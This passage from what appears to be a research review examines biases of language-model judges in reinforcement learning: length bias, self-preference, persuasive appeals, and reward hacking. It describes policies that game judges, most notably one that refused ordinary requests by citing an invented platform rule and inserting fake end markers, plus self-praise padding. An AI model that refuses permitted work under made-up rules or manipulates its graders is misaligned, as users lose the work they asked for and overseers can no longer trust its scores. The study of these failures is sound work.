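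In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that nine judges gave higher scores to longer answers. The association practically disappeared once they controlled for the scores that people had given the same answers, so those judges favored length about as much as the human raters did. Whether a judge favors length more than people do therefore depends on the judge, and a developer has to measure it for the one in use.

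Some large estimates of length's effect do not separate length from quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings, and of up to 3.00 places for longer conversations. The comparison controlled for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer, but not for the answer's quality, so the longer answers may have deserved their higher rankings.

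A judge's preference for longer answers may not matter much when ranking models. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every judge it tested preferred the longer of two equally rated spoken answers, yet the ranking of models hardly changed, partly because only about a fifth of the pairs were that close. The preference matters more in training. GRPO compares several answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and these will often be close in quality, so a small preference for length can decide which of them training reinforces.

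### Training runs in which answers grew

Of the three biases, length has the clearest evidence from training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to give better chat answers, and its average answer on the Arena-Hard benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A second version of the training rescaled the reward to account for length. Its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and its benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. That gain was at least comparable to ordinary GRPO's, so the extra 1,200 tokens had added little or nothing to the score.

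In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing a length penalty also made output increasingly long and unstable. Answers nearly tripled in length in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric training.

Growth in answer length doesn't by itself prove that the judge rewards length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, describes two possible causes. One is the reward model, since an earlier study of training on human feedback found that most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The other is GRPO, whose way of averaging over tokens can lengthen answers, especially wrong ones, even when a program checks them instead of a judge. The Qwen3-8B comparison shows that the growth was unnecessary. But because a reward that accounts for length counteracts both causes, the comparison can't show how much of the growth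 came from the reward.

### Telling self-preference from better answers

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own answers above equally good answers from other models. Family preference is the same tendency towards related models, as when a Qwen judge favours another Qwen model's answers. Both are hard to measure because, when the judge is a strong model, the answers it favours may actually be better.

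*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how easily quality can be mistaken for bias. Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's and gave itself 52.3% of the wins. Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same answers, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But a panel of three other models gave Qwen 54.5%, so by the panel's standard Qwen underrated itself. The paper measures self-preference as the judge's figure minus the panel's, here −2.2 points. On 100 questions, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

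By this measure, small judges were far more biased than large ones. Among Qwen2.5 models compared with Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion. But some of that difference could come from incompetence. A judge that guesses gives itself about half the wins, while the panel presumably gives a tiny model very few wins against a 70B model, so guessing alone could produce a gap this large.

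Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid this problem by comparing only answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored every answer from 0 to 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones, seeing every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The bias is

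$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{others}}$$

where ρ_own is how often the judge chose its own answer, and ρ_others is how often it chose a designated answer when neither of the two was its own.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer of another model | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
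| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. Llama 3.2 3B was one of those three, but its verdicts depended on which answer came first. It almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped.

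Yang and colleagues also had the more biased judges choose between the two answers on each of five named qualities, including accuracy and clarity, with the majority deciding the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores as their standard. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three people rate each one, and fitted the judges' scores with a regression that in simplified form is

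$$\text{judge's score} = a + b \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{own} + \lambda \times \text{family}$$

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and "family" is 1 if a related model did, and both are otherwise 0. A judge with a γ of 0.25 scores its own answer 0.25 higher than another model's answer with the same human score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive γ, two older Claude models had a γ near zero, and Llama 3 8B had a negative one. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from related models, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The self-preference was only around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, where 0.02 can change a ranking.

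Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in one study, while its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models in another. The studies used different methods, so this may not be a real change between versions, but it is still a reason not to assume that findings about one version apply to the next.

### Judges and their relatives

A policy in training is rarely an exact copy of its judge, so a judge's preference for answers from its own model family matters more here than its preference for its own answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers from all four, producing 9,312 verdicts, and no judge saw its own answers. For each family's answers, they compared the support from the judge in the same family with the support from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for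 the others would have made a strong family look biased, because its answers win more often.

| Family of the answers | Support from related judge | Support from other judges | Difference | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |

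The differences come from unrounded figures. Qwen and Yi both favored related models by the same 7.6 points, although the obvious measure suggests that Qwen is very biased and Yi is not biased at all. The result held when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on part of the data.

A likely reason judges give higher scores to answers from their own model family is that this text is more predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to answers from their own family and −1.38 to the rest, so a typical token was about twice as probable in a same-family answer. Controlling for this probability cut the family effect in their regression by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This is a correlation, and predictability may not be the cause, but a result from Chen and colleagues is consistent with it. When another model rewrote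 both answers in one common style, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

Self-preference may be weaker when the judge is deciding a plain question of fact. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), judges from the Claude and GPT families decided whether an AI agent had cheated on a task. Any leniency towards models from their own family was under three percentage points and not statistically significant.

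### Training a policy with a related judge

Developers often choose a policy and a judge from the same model family, as Zhao and colleagues did in the run that collapsed into "Thought Process:". If the judge added the same bonus to every answer from its own family, the bonus would cancel out under GRPO, because every answer in a group comes from the same policy.

The judge's preference for predictable text could still affect training, because some answers in a group are more predictable to the judge than others. If those answers get higher scores, training would push the policy towards the judge's phrasing. A judge from another model family might have the same effect, though the policy would start further from that judge's style. People reading the critiques might not notice, because a similarity to the judge's own style is unlikely to appear there as a reason for the score.

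This remains an inference from fixed tests, and the training evidence is ambiguous. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judges. They measured each judge's agreement with stronger reference judges by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement. Policies trained with Qwen3-8B as the judge, which had an F1 of about 0.76, scored below the untrained model on hard medical questions. Gemma 4 26B had the same F1, but training with it produced some of the best policies. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy still improved on its starting score when trained with LFM2 24B, a judge from another family with an F1 of only 0.54.

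Overall accuracy doesn't account for the failure. Self-preference is one possible explanation, but the policy may have exploited some other weakness in Qwen3-8B, perhaps with an empty answer of the kind described earlier. Plesner and colleagues do not identify the cause. A better test would be to train one policy with several equally accurate judges from different model families, then check whether its writing moves towards each judge's.

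Firmer evidence shows that a policy can pick up a judge's biases in general. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a judge treats a certain kind of correct answer as doubtful, the policy learns to refuse to give it, even though it could answer correctly. A panel of judges did not help if they shared the bias. The same presumably applies to a shared preference, which is a reason to draw a panel from several model families.

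### Sentences that ask for a better mark

A policy can also address the judge directly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can You Trick the Grader?* using mathematics, where complimenting the judge should not change the score. They had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors to questions from six benchmarks, and asked 14 judges to score them from 0 to 5. They then added sentences making one of seven persuasive appeals and had the judges score the solutions again.

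The table below covers four of the judges (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on the six benchmarks, or 24 cases for each appeal. Hwang and colleagues report the average rise only for the cases where the score went up. The last column gives the average change over all 24 cases, calculated from their table of scores.

| Appeal | What the added text does | Cases with a higher score | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all cases |
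|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Says the judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to repay the effort made | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Says a logical model will naturally agree | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Says an expert has checked the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
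| Majority | Says most people agree | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

The last column shows that flattery did almost nothing on average, and that appeals to the majority or to pity lowered scores. GPT-4o was the hardest of the four models to persuade. Its average score rose noticeably only for consistency and reciprocity, by less than 2% each, and the appeal to the majority lowered it by 4.5%. The largest single rise was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19.

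These changes are small compared with the judges' ordinary leniency. Even without a persuasive appeal, the four judges gave the faulty solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5.

Appeals worked better when combined. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, adding both the consistency and the identity appeal raised scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the benchmark. In direct comparisons between two solutions, the consistency appeal raised a solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other solution's share hardly changed, so most of the new wins had previously been ties. Larger judges were not reliably harder to persuade. Appeals swayed Llama 3.1 70B more often than the 8-billion-parameter version. Explicitly telling judges to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but not others, including reciprocity and identity.

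### Plain explanations mislead as much as rhetoric

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, reported that an answer can mislead a judge without rhetoric. They gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The answer appeared either by itself or with a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

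| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

All three kinds of explanation had nearly the same effect. Three language models rated each technique from 1 to 5 for how rhetorical it was. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the drop in rejected wrong answers. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejections by 15.2 points, and dense information, the least rhetorical, lowered them by 14.4. No technique averaged above 3, so the result may not extend to very heavy rhetoric.

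The explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues separate this willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong, with two standard measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\,]$$

CRR is the share of wrong answers rejected, IRR is the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge better distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the averages in the first two rows of the table, c falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while d′ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. Accuracy barely reflects this shift. It fell by less than two percentage points, because accepting more correct answers nearly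 made up for accepting more wrong ones.

The explanation misled judges only when it supported the answer being judged. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from another question made them much stricter. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna was misled like the others on a second dataset.

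Hwang and colleagues' appeals were generic and still raised scores, so the two studies don't fully agree. They used different judges and tasks, and nobody has tested the effect of adding appeals to answers with and without a specific explanation. Cai and colleagues' result is more worrying for training, because a developer can search a policy's answers for flattery or invented experts, but a coherent explanation of a wrong answer looks just like the text the reward is supposed to encourage.

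### What a policy does with a planted bias

Both persuasion studies are fixed tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) comes closer to training. It describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's prompt to get higher scores, without changing the model's weights. The program detected that the judge heavily favored certain keywords, and it changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them.

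In the CHERRL set-up, Wang and colleagues trained a policy with a bonus of 0.5 for answers that had a chosen feature. A second judge decided whether an answer had the feature, which kept the bonus separate from the ordinary judge's score (the clean score). They could therefore measure exactly how much of the reward came from the bias, which is impossible with a judge's natural biases. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges.

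Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature have passed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The ranges below run from the earliest result to the latest.

| Dataset | Favoured feature | Start of exploitation | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
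| HealthBench | Blessing or kind closing words | step 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | step 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | step 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | | |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | step 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | step 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | step 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing or kind closing words | none | | |

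The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 and 0.17/0.83 = 0.20, a ratio of about 0.54. A policy learning to write good answers would then also learn to praise itself less, and the bonus would have to overcome that effect. When the ratio is near 1, there is no such effect to overcome.

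Within each dataset, the higher a feature's odds ratio, the earlier the policy began exploiting it. With only three exploited features per dataset, chance alone would produce this order in both datasets about once in 36 times. The order also held when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some of the runs. Odds ratios do not explain why the policy never exploited two other features, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the features' rarity.

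Once exploitation had begun, it usually spread quickly, except with the format bonus on VerInstruct, which rewarded a strict three-part structure. The share of top-scoring answers with that structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. This was probably because Qwen3-4B had trouble producing the format. Even when asked directly, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

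CHERRL's bonus is much larger than most natural biases. Hwang and colleagues' strongest persuasive appeal added about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a twentieth of CHERRL's bonus if its clean score uses the same scale. GRPO can amplify a small difference when a group's clean scores are nearly equal, but CHERRL doesn't show how long a policy would take to find a bias that small.

Exploitation lowered scores on separate benchmarks. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions, and the HealthBench column uses questions like those the policy trained on.

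| Policy | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for blessing or kind closing words | not exploited | 43.2 |

On VerInstruct, every exploiting policy ended up worse than before training. On HealthBench, only the self-praising policy got worse, while the other two improved, but less than they would have with a clean reward. A developer who compared those two only with the starting model would see progress and might never discover the exploitation.

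Scores also depend on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features that their planted bonuses rewarded. If so, a reference judge that shares the training judge's preferences can score an exploiting policy above a clean one.

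## Does writing out its reasoning protect a judge?

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer should catch flaws that a judge giving only a score would miss. On fixed tests, judges that reason do usually agree better with the reference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of judge in training.

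They followed Gao and colleagues in letting a strong model stand in for human judgment. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, reasoning at length before each score. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. The direct-scoring judges learned to output the score alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning along with its scores, which is called distillation. They then went through a round of GRPO with the reward

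$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the reference judge's score and ŝ the trained judge's. An error of three points still earns 0.89. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish cleanly, since 5% to 10% of their outputs had been malformed, for example by repeating themselves without stopping.

Three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The judges had instructions to rate an answer as very poor if it seemed crafted to win a high score, because early trials had produced such answers.

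Every policy trained against a direct-scoring judge exploited it. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing policies for moving away from the starting policy, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented it.

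Policies trained with the distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters again reached almost the maximum training reward, but this time their reference scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Reference scores fell only with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and they fell less than with its direct-scoring counterpart. Based on the scores alone, reasoning seemed to have solved the problem for all but the smallest judge.

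### A policy that learned to refuse

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that it consistently used one strategy. For example, when a prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, the policy refused, saying that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, followed by a comment that the refusal was correct, an invented rule forbidding exactly what the user had asked for, and many lines repeating that the request broke the rule.

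The reference judge gave this answer a 9, the top score. In its reasoning, the judge treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was therefore right, and stated that the answer contained no adversarial content. It did carry out the check its instructions asked for, but relied on a false premise from the answer itself. Li and colleagues saw a judge go wrong by using its rationale to supply an answer the policy had left out, then approving the response.

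Liu and colleagues changed the format and content of the reference judge's prompt several times and added rules aimed at this trick, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment, GPT-4.1, which compared the policy's answers with a baseline model's on Arena-Hard. These are some of the scores on the benchmark's creative writing questions:

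| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the reasoning judge | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% |

The same policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical questions. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model.

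A judge that compares two answers was no safer. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge of this type, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, close to o3 on both. Its outputs contained fake end-of-file markers and repeated self-praise. They also restated the user's request, adding requirements that the policy's own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark the other answer down for missing them.

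### When the exploit fools the reference judge too

The usual way to detect exploitation is to compare the training reward with the reference score. Write each as true quality q plus that judge's error:

$$\text{gap} = (q + e_{\text{train}}) - (q + e_{\text{ref}}) = e_{\text{train}} - e_{\text{ref}}$$

True quality cancels out of the gap between the two judges' scores, so the gap measures only the errors they don't share. If a refusal deserves a 1 and both judges give it a 9, each is wrong by eight points but the gap is zero, as it would be for an excellent answer that both scored correctly.

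The rising reference scores therefore can't show that the reasoning judges were better protected. The reference judge could detect how the direct-scoring judges failed, but not how the reasoning judges failed. No human raters scored either set of policies, so it is unknown which were worse.

A second reference judge might not have exposed the problem. The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 is a different model from gpt-oss-120b, compared answers in pairs, and saw different questions. Both models come from OpenAI, though, so a judge from another developer might have reacted differently. Reading a handful of answers was enough to find the refusals.

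### Longer reasoning and borrowed reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what made the difference. Some reasoning judges skipped distillation and learned only from the scores, through GRPO, so they had to develop their own way of reasoning. Others imitated shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. In a third variation, a direct-scoring judge received a rubric that the reference judge had written for each prompt. The table compares these judges with the originals. It reports agreement with the reference judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

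| Judge | Agreement | Did the reference judge's scores reveal exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score with rubrics | 89.72 | Yes |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, 982 tokens on average | 89.34 | No |
| 14B, direct score | 87.82 | Yes |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, 200 tokens | 85.99 | Partly |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Yes |
| 4B, distilled long reasoning | 85.94 | No |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Yes |
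| 8B, distilled reasoning, 43 tokens | 79.88 | Yes |

A judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed test set doesn't predict whether policies will exploit it. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and its policies still visibly exploited it. Rubrics raised the agreement of a 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.73 to 60.90 before fine-tuning, but added only two points after it. Two other judges with nearly equal agreement (85.99 and 85.94) had opposite results, and the smaller judge looked better.

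Policies showed fewer signs of exploiting judges that wrote longer reasoning. Policies trained against the judge that wrote 43 tokens reached high training rewards sooner than those trained against the judge that wrote 200, and they did worse on the reference scores. Neither group matched the average reference scores of policies trained against the judge that wrote 982 tokens. The judge with the shortest reasoning also had fewer training examples (about 125,000, compared with about 165,000 for the other two), so reasoning length was not the only difference between the judges.

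Liu and colleagues conclude that a good reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning during training. A less reassuring explanation that also fits the results is that a judge trained to reason like the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, may also have picked up its weaknesses, so an answer that fools one will often fool the other. A judge that develops its own reasoning has different weaknesses, and the reference judge can detect when a policy exploits them. On this account, distillation and longer reasoning made exploitation harder to see without making it rarer. GPT-4.1 accepted the same answers, which is some evidence that the weakness isn't peculiar to gpt-oss-120b, but the reference judge would also miss a weakness that many judges share.

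The experiment cannot show whether judges are harder to exploit when they write out their reasoning, because it used the same model as both teacher and reference. An experiment that trained the judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and had people score the policies would answer the question.

### The opposite ranking in creative writing

A second training comparison favoured judges that don't reason. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two short stories. Some answered immediately and others reasoned first. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes, and it gave its verdict without reasoning.

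The reasoning judges agreed better with the reference than the immediate-answer judges did at every size. Yet policies trained with the immediate-answer judges reached a higher peak score in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Lyu and colleagues had also found that the more accurate of two related judges was easier to exploit.

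Raychev and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on their reference judge. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the immediate-answer side's story in 42, which is no better than chance. Some very repetitive writing also scored highly. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best immediate-answer policy opened with the same line.

The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. In both, the training judges that did better worked the same way as the reference judge, which wrote out its reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment but not in Raychev and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges therefore had no reasoning to imitate and learned from verdicts alone, much like the undistilled judges that failed in the other study. Raychev and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train the judges that answered immediately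 and GRPO to train those that reasoned, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Training runs in which critiques helped

Other experiments found that written critiques did make a reward harder to exploit. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on Chinese writing tasks with two different rewards. One came from a standard single-number reward model. The other came from a judge that wrote principles for the task, wrote a critique of two answers and then scored both.

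| Measure | Single-number reward model | Critique-writing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cultural and creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy on everyday writing | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Average length of the policy's answers | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of needless self-explanation | 417 | 58 |
| Policy's score on the developers' own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |

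The critique-writing judge was less accurate on prepared pairs but trained the better policy. The policy trained with the single-number model soon produced largely unreadable gibberish, padded with explanations of how well its answers met the request. WritingBench, a public benchmark, still gave that policy the higher score, another case where an outside evaluation did not detect an exploit. The developers detected it with their own test, which used a scoring model they had found to agree well with people.

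Human raters gave more modest support. On 166 prompts, they compared two policies trained from a stronger starting model, one with each reward. The critique-trained policy won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a margin that could easily be due to chance. It beat its own starting model more clearly, by 47 to 13.

The resistance to padding may not have come from the critiques, because the judge compared answers in pairs while the reward model scored them singly, and the training algorithms also differed. Jia and colleagues' result still shows that a whole method built around critiques can resist padding, which is useful to a developer choosing between the two methods.

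The most convincing positive result comes from mathematics, where known answers can replace the reference judge. *ScalePRM* (2025) presents a method for training a model that writes out its reasoning while checking solutions step by step. In early training runs, policies appended a different problem to their answer. The model graded that problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero. When the reward depended partly on the share of correct steps, policies split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the reward divided the credit by the number of steps, they put the entire solution into one step and scored 1 out of 1.

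Even so, a policy trained with this kind of reward did better at competition mathematics than one trained on the correct answers. A persuasive refusal would score nothing on such a test, so the gain must reflect better problem-solving. This kind of reward could therefore still produce a real improvement, even though reasoning did not stop exploitation in the early runs.

### Rewarding judges for sound reasons

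Reasoning may help more when training rewards its quality as well as the final verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first compared two critique-writing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved steadily, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The judges differed in their reasons. Suppose a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and one answer is kind while the other is clinical. A judge can choose the kind answer because it uses bullet points, which is the right verdict for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference rationale for each pair and check whether the judge's rationale identified the same decisive points. Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if the rationale passes too:

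$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons})$$

On one benchmark, RRM-32B's verdicts were correct 74.7% of the time, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts had unsound reasons. Its fidelity, the share of all verdicts that were correct and had sound reasons, was therefore 30.6%. For Qwen3-14B, 40.0% of correct verdicts had unsound reasons, and fidelity was 44.5%. A sound rationale may not be what produced the verdict, but fidelity separates these two judges when accuracy could not.

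Fidelity correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but the gap is much smaller and rests on only six judges.

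Lai and colleagues then trained some judges with a reward of 1 only when both the verdict and the rationale were right, and others on the verdict alone. Training on the verdict alone made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate but increased its share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the rationale as well reduced that share to 29.2%. The table shows how a Qwen3-8B policy performed after training with each judge. It gives separate averages for five benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and for three graded by language models.

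| Judge used in training | Five checkable benchmarks | Three judged benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and rationales | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and rationales | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Rewarding sound rationales helped on every benchmark. On the checkable ones, which don't use a judge, it reduced the damage from training but didn't improve on the starting policy. The large gains were all on the three benchmarks graded by language models, including Arena-Hard, where Liu and colleagues' refusing policy scored so high. Training on conversation shouldn't be expected to improve mathematics, so the lack of gains on the checkable benchmarks doesn't count against the method, but human ratings would make the case for it much stronger.

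*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar benefit from rewarding a judge for consistent rationales. The policy trained with that judge did better on both parts of Arena-Hard than one trained with a verdict-only judge, with a 7% gain in creative writing. The paper's explanation is that a judge trained only on verdicts can overlook implicit constraints in writing prompts, such as required elements. This evidence also depends on a language model's grading.

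A judge that is rewarded for its critiques can in turn exploit that reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a judge first rewarded for covering the points human critics had made learned to write too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points. After longer training, the judge began repeating identical critiques, which raised its critique reward while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then had to instruct the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

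## What goes wrong when a policy is optimized against a fixed set of named dimensions?

A policy can raise its total score from a fixed-attribute reward model without getting better, even though its answers can't change which criteria the model applies. It can get worse on a quality that isn't among the named dimensions, raise a dimension's score without improving the quality it is named after, or gain points on easy dimensions while its score on a harder one falls.

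### A quality missing from the list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze the harm from optimizing an incomplete objective. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective. The person always wants more of every attribute, but resources are too limited for all of them to increase together.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers list only revenue and engagement. Suppose the listed attributes start at 1 each and the omitted ones at 7 each, and the system always uses its whole budget:

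| Each listed attribute | Each omitted attribute | Listed total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 13 | 18.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
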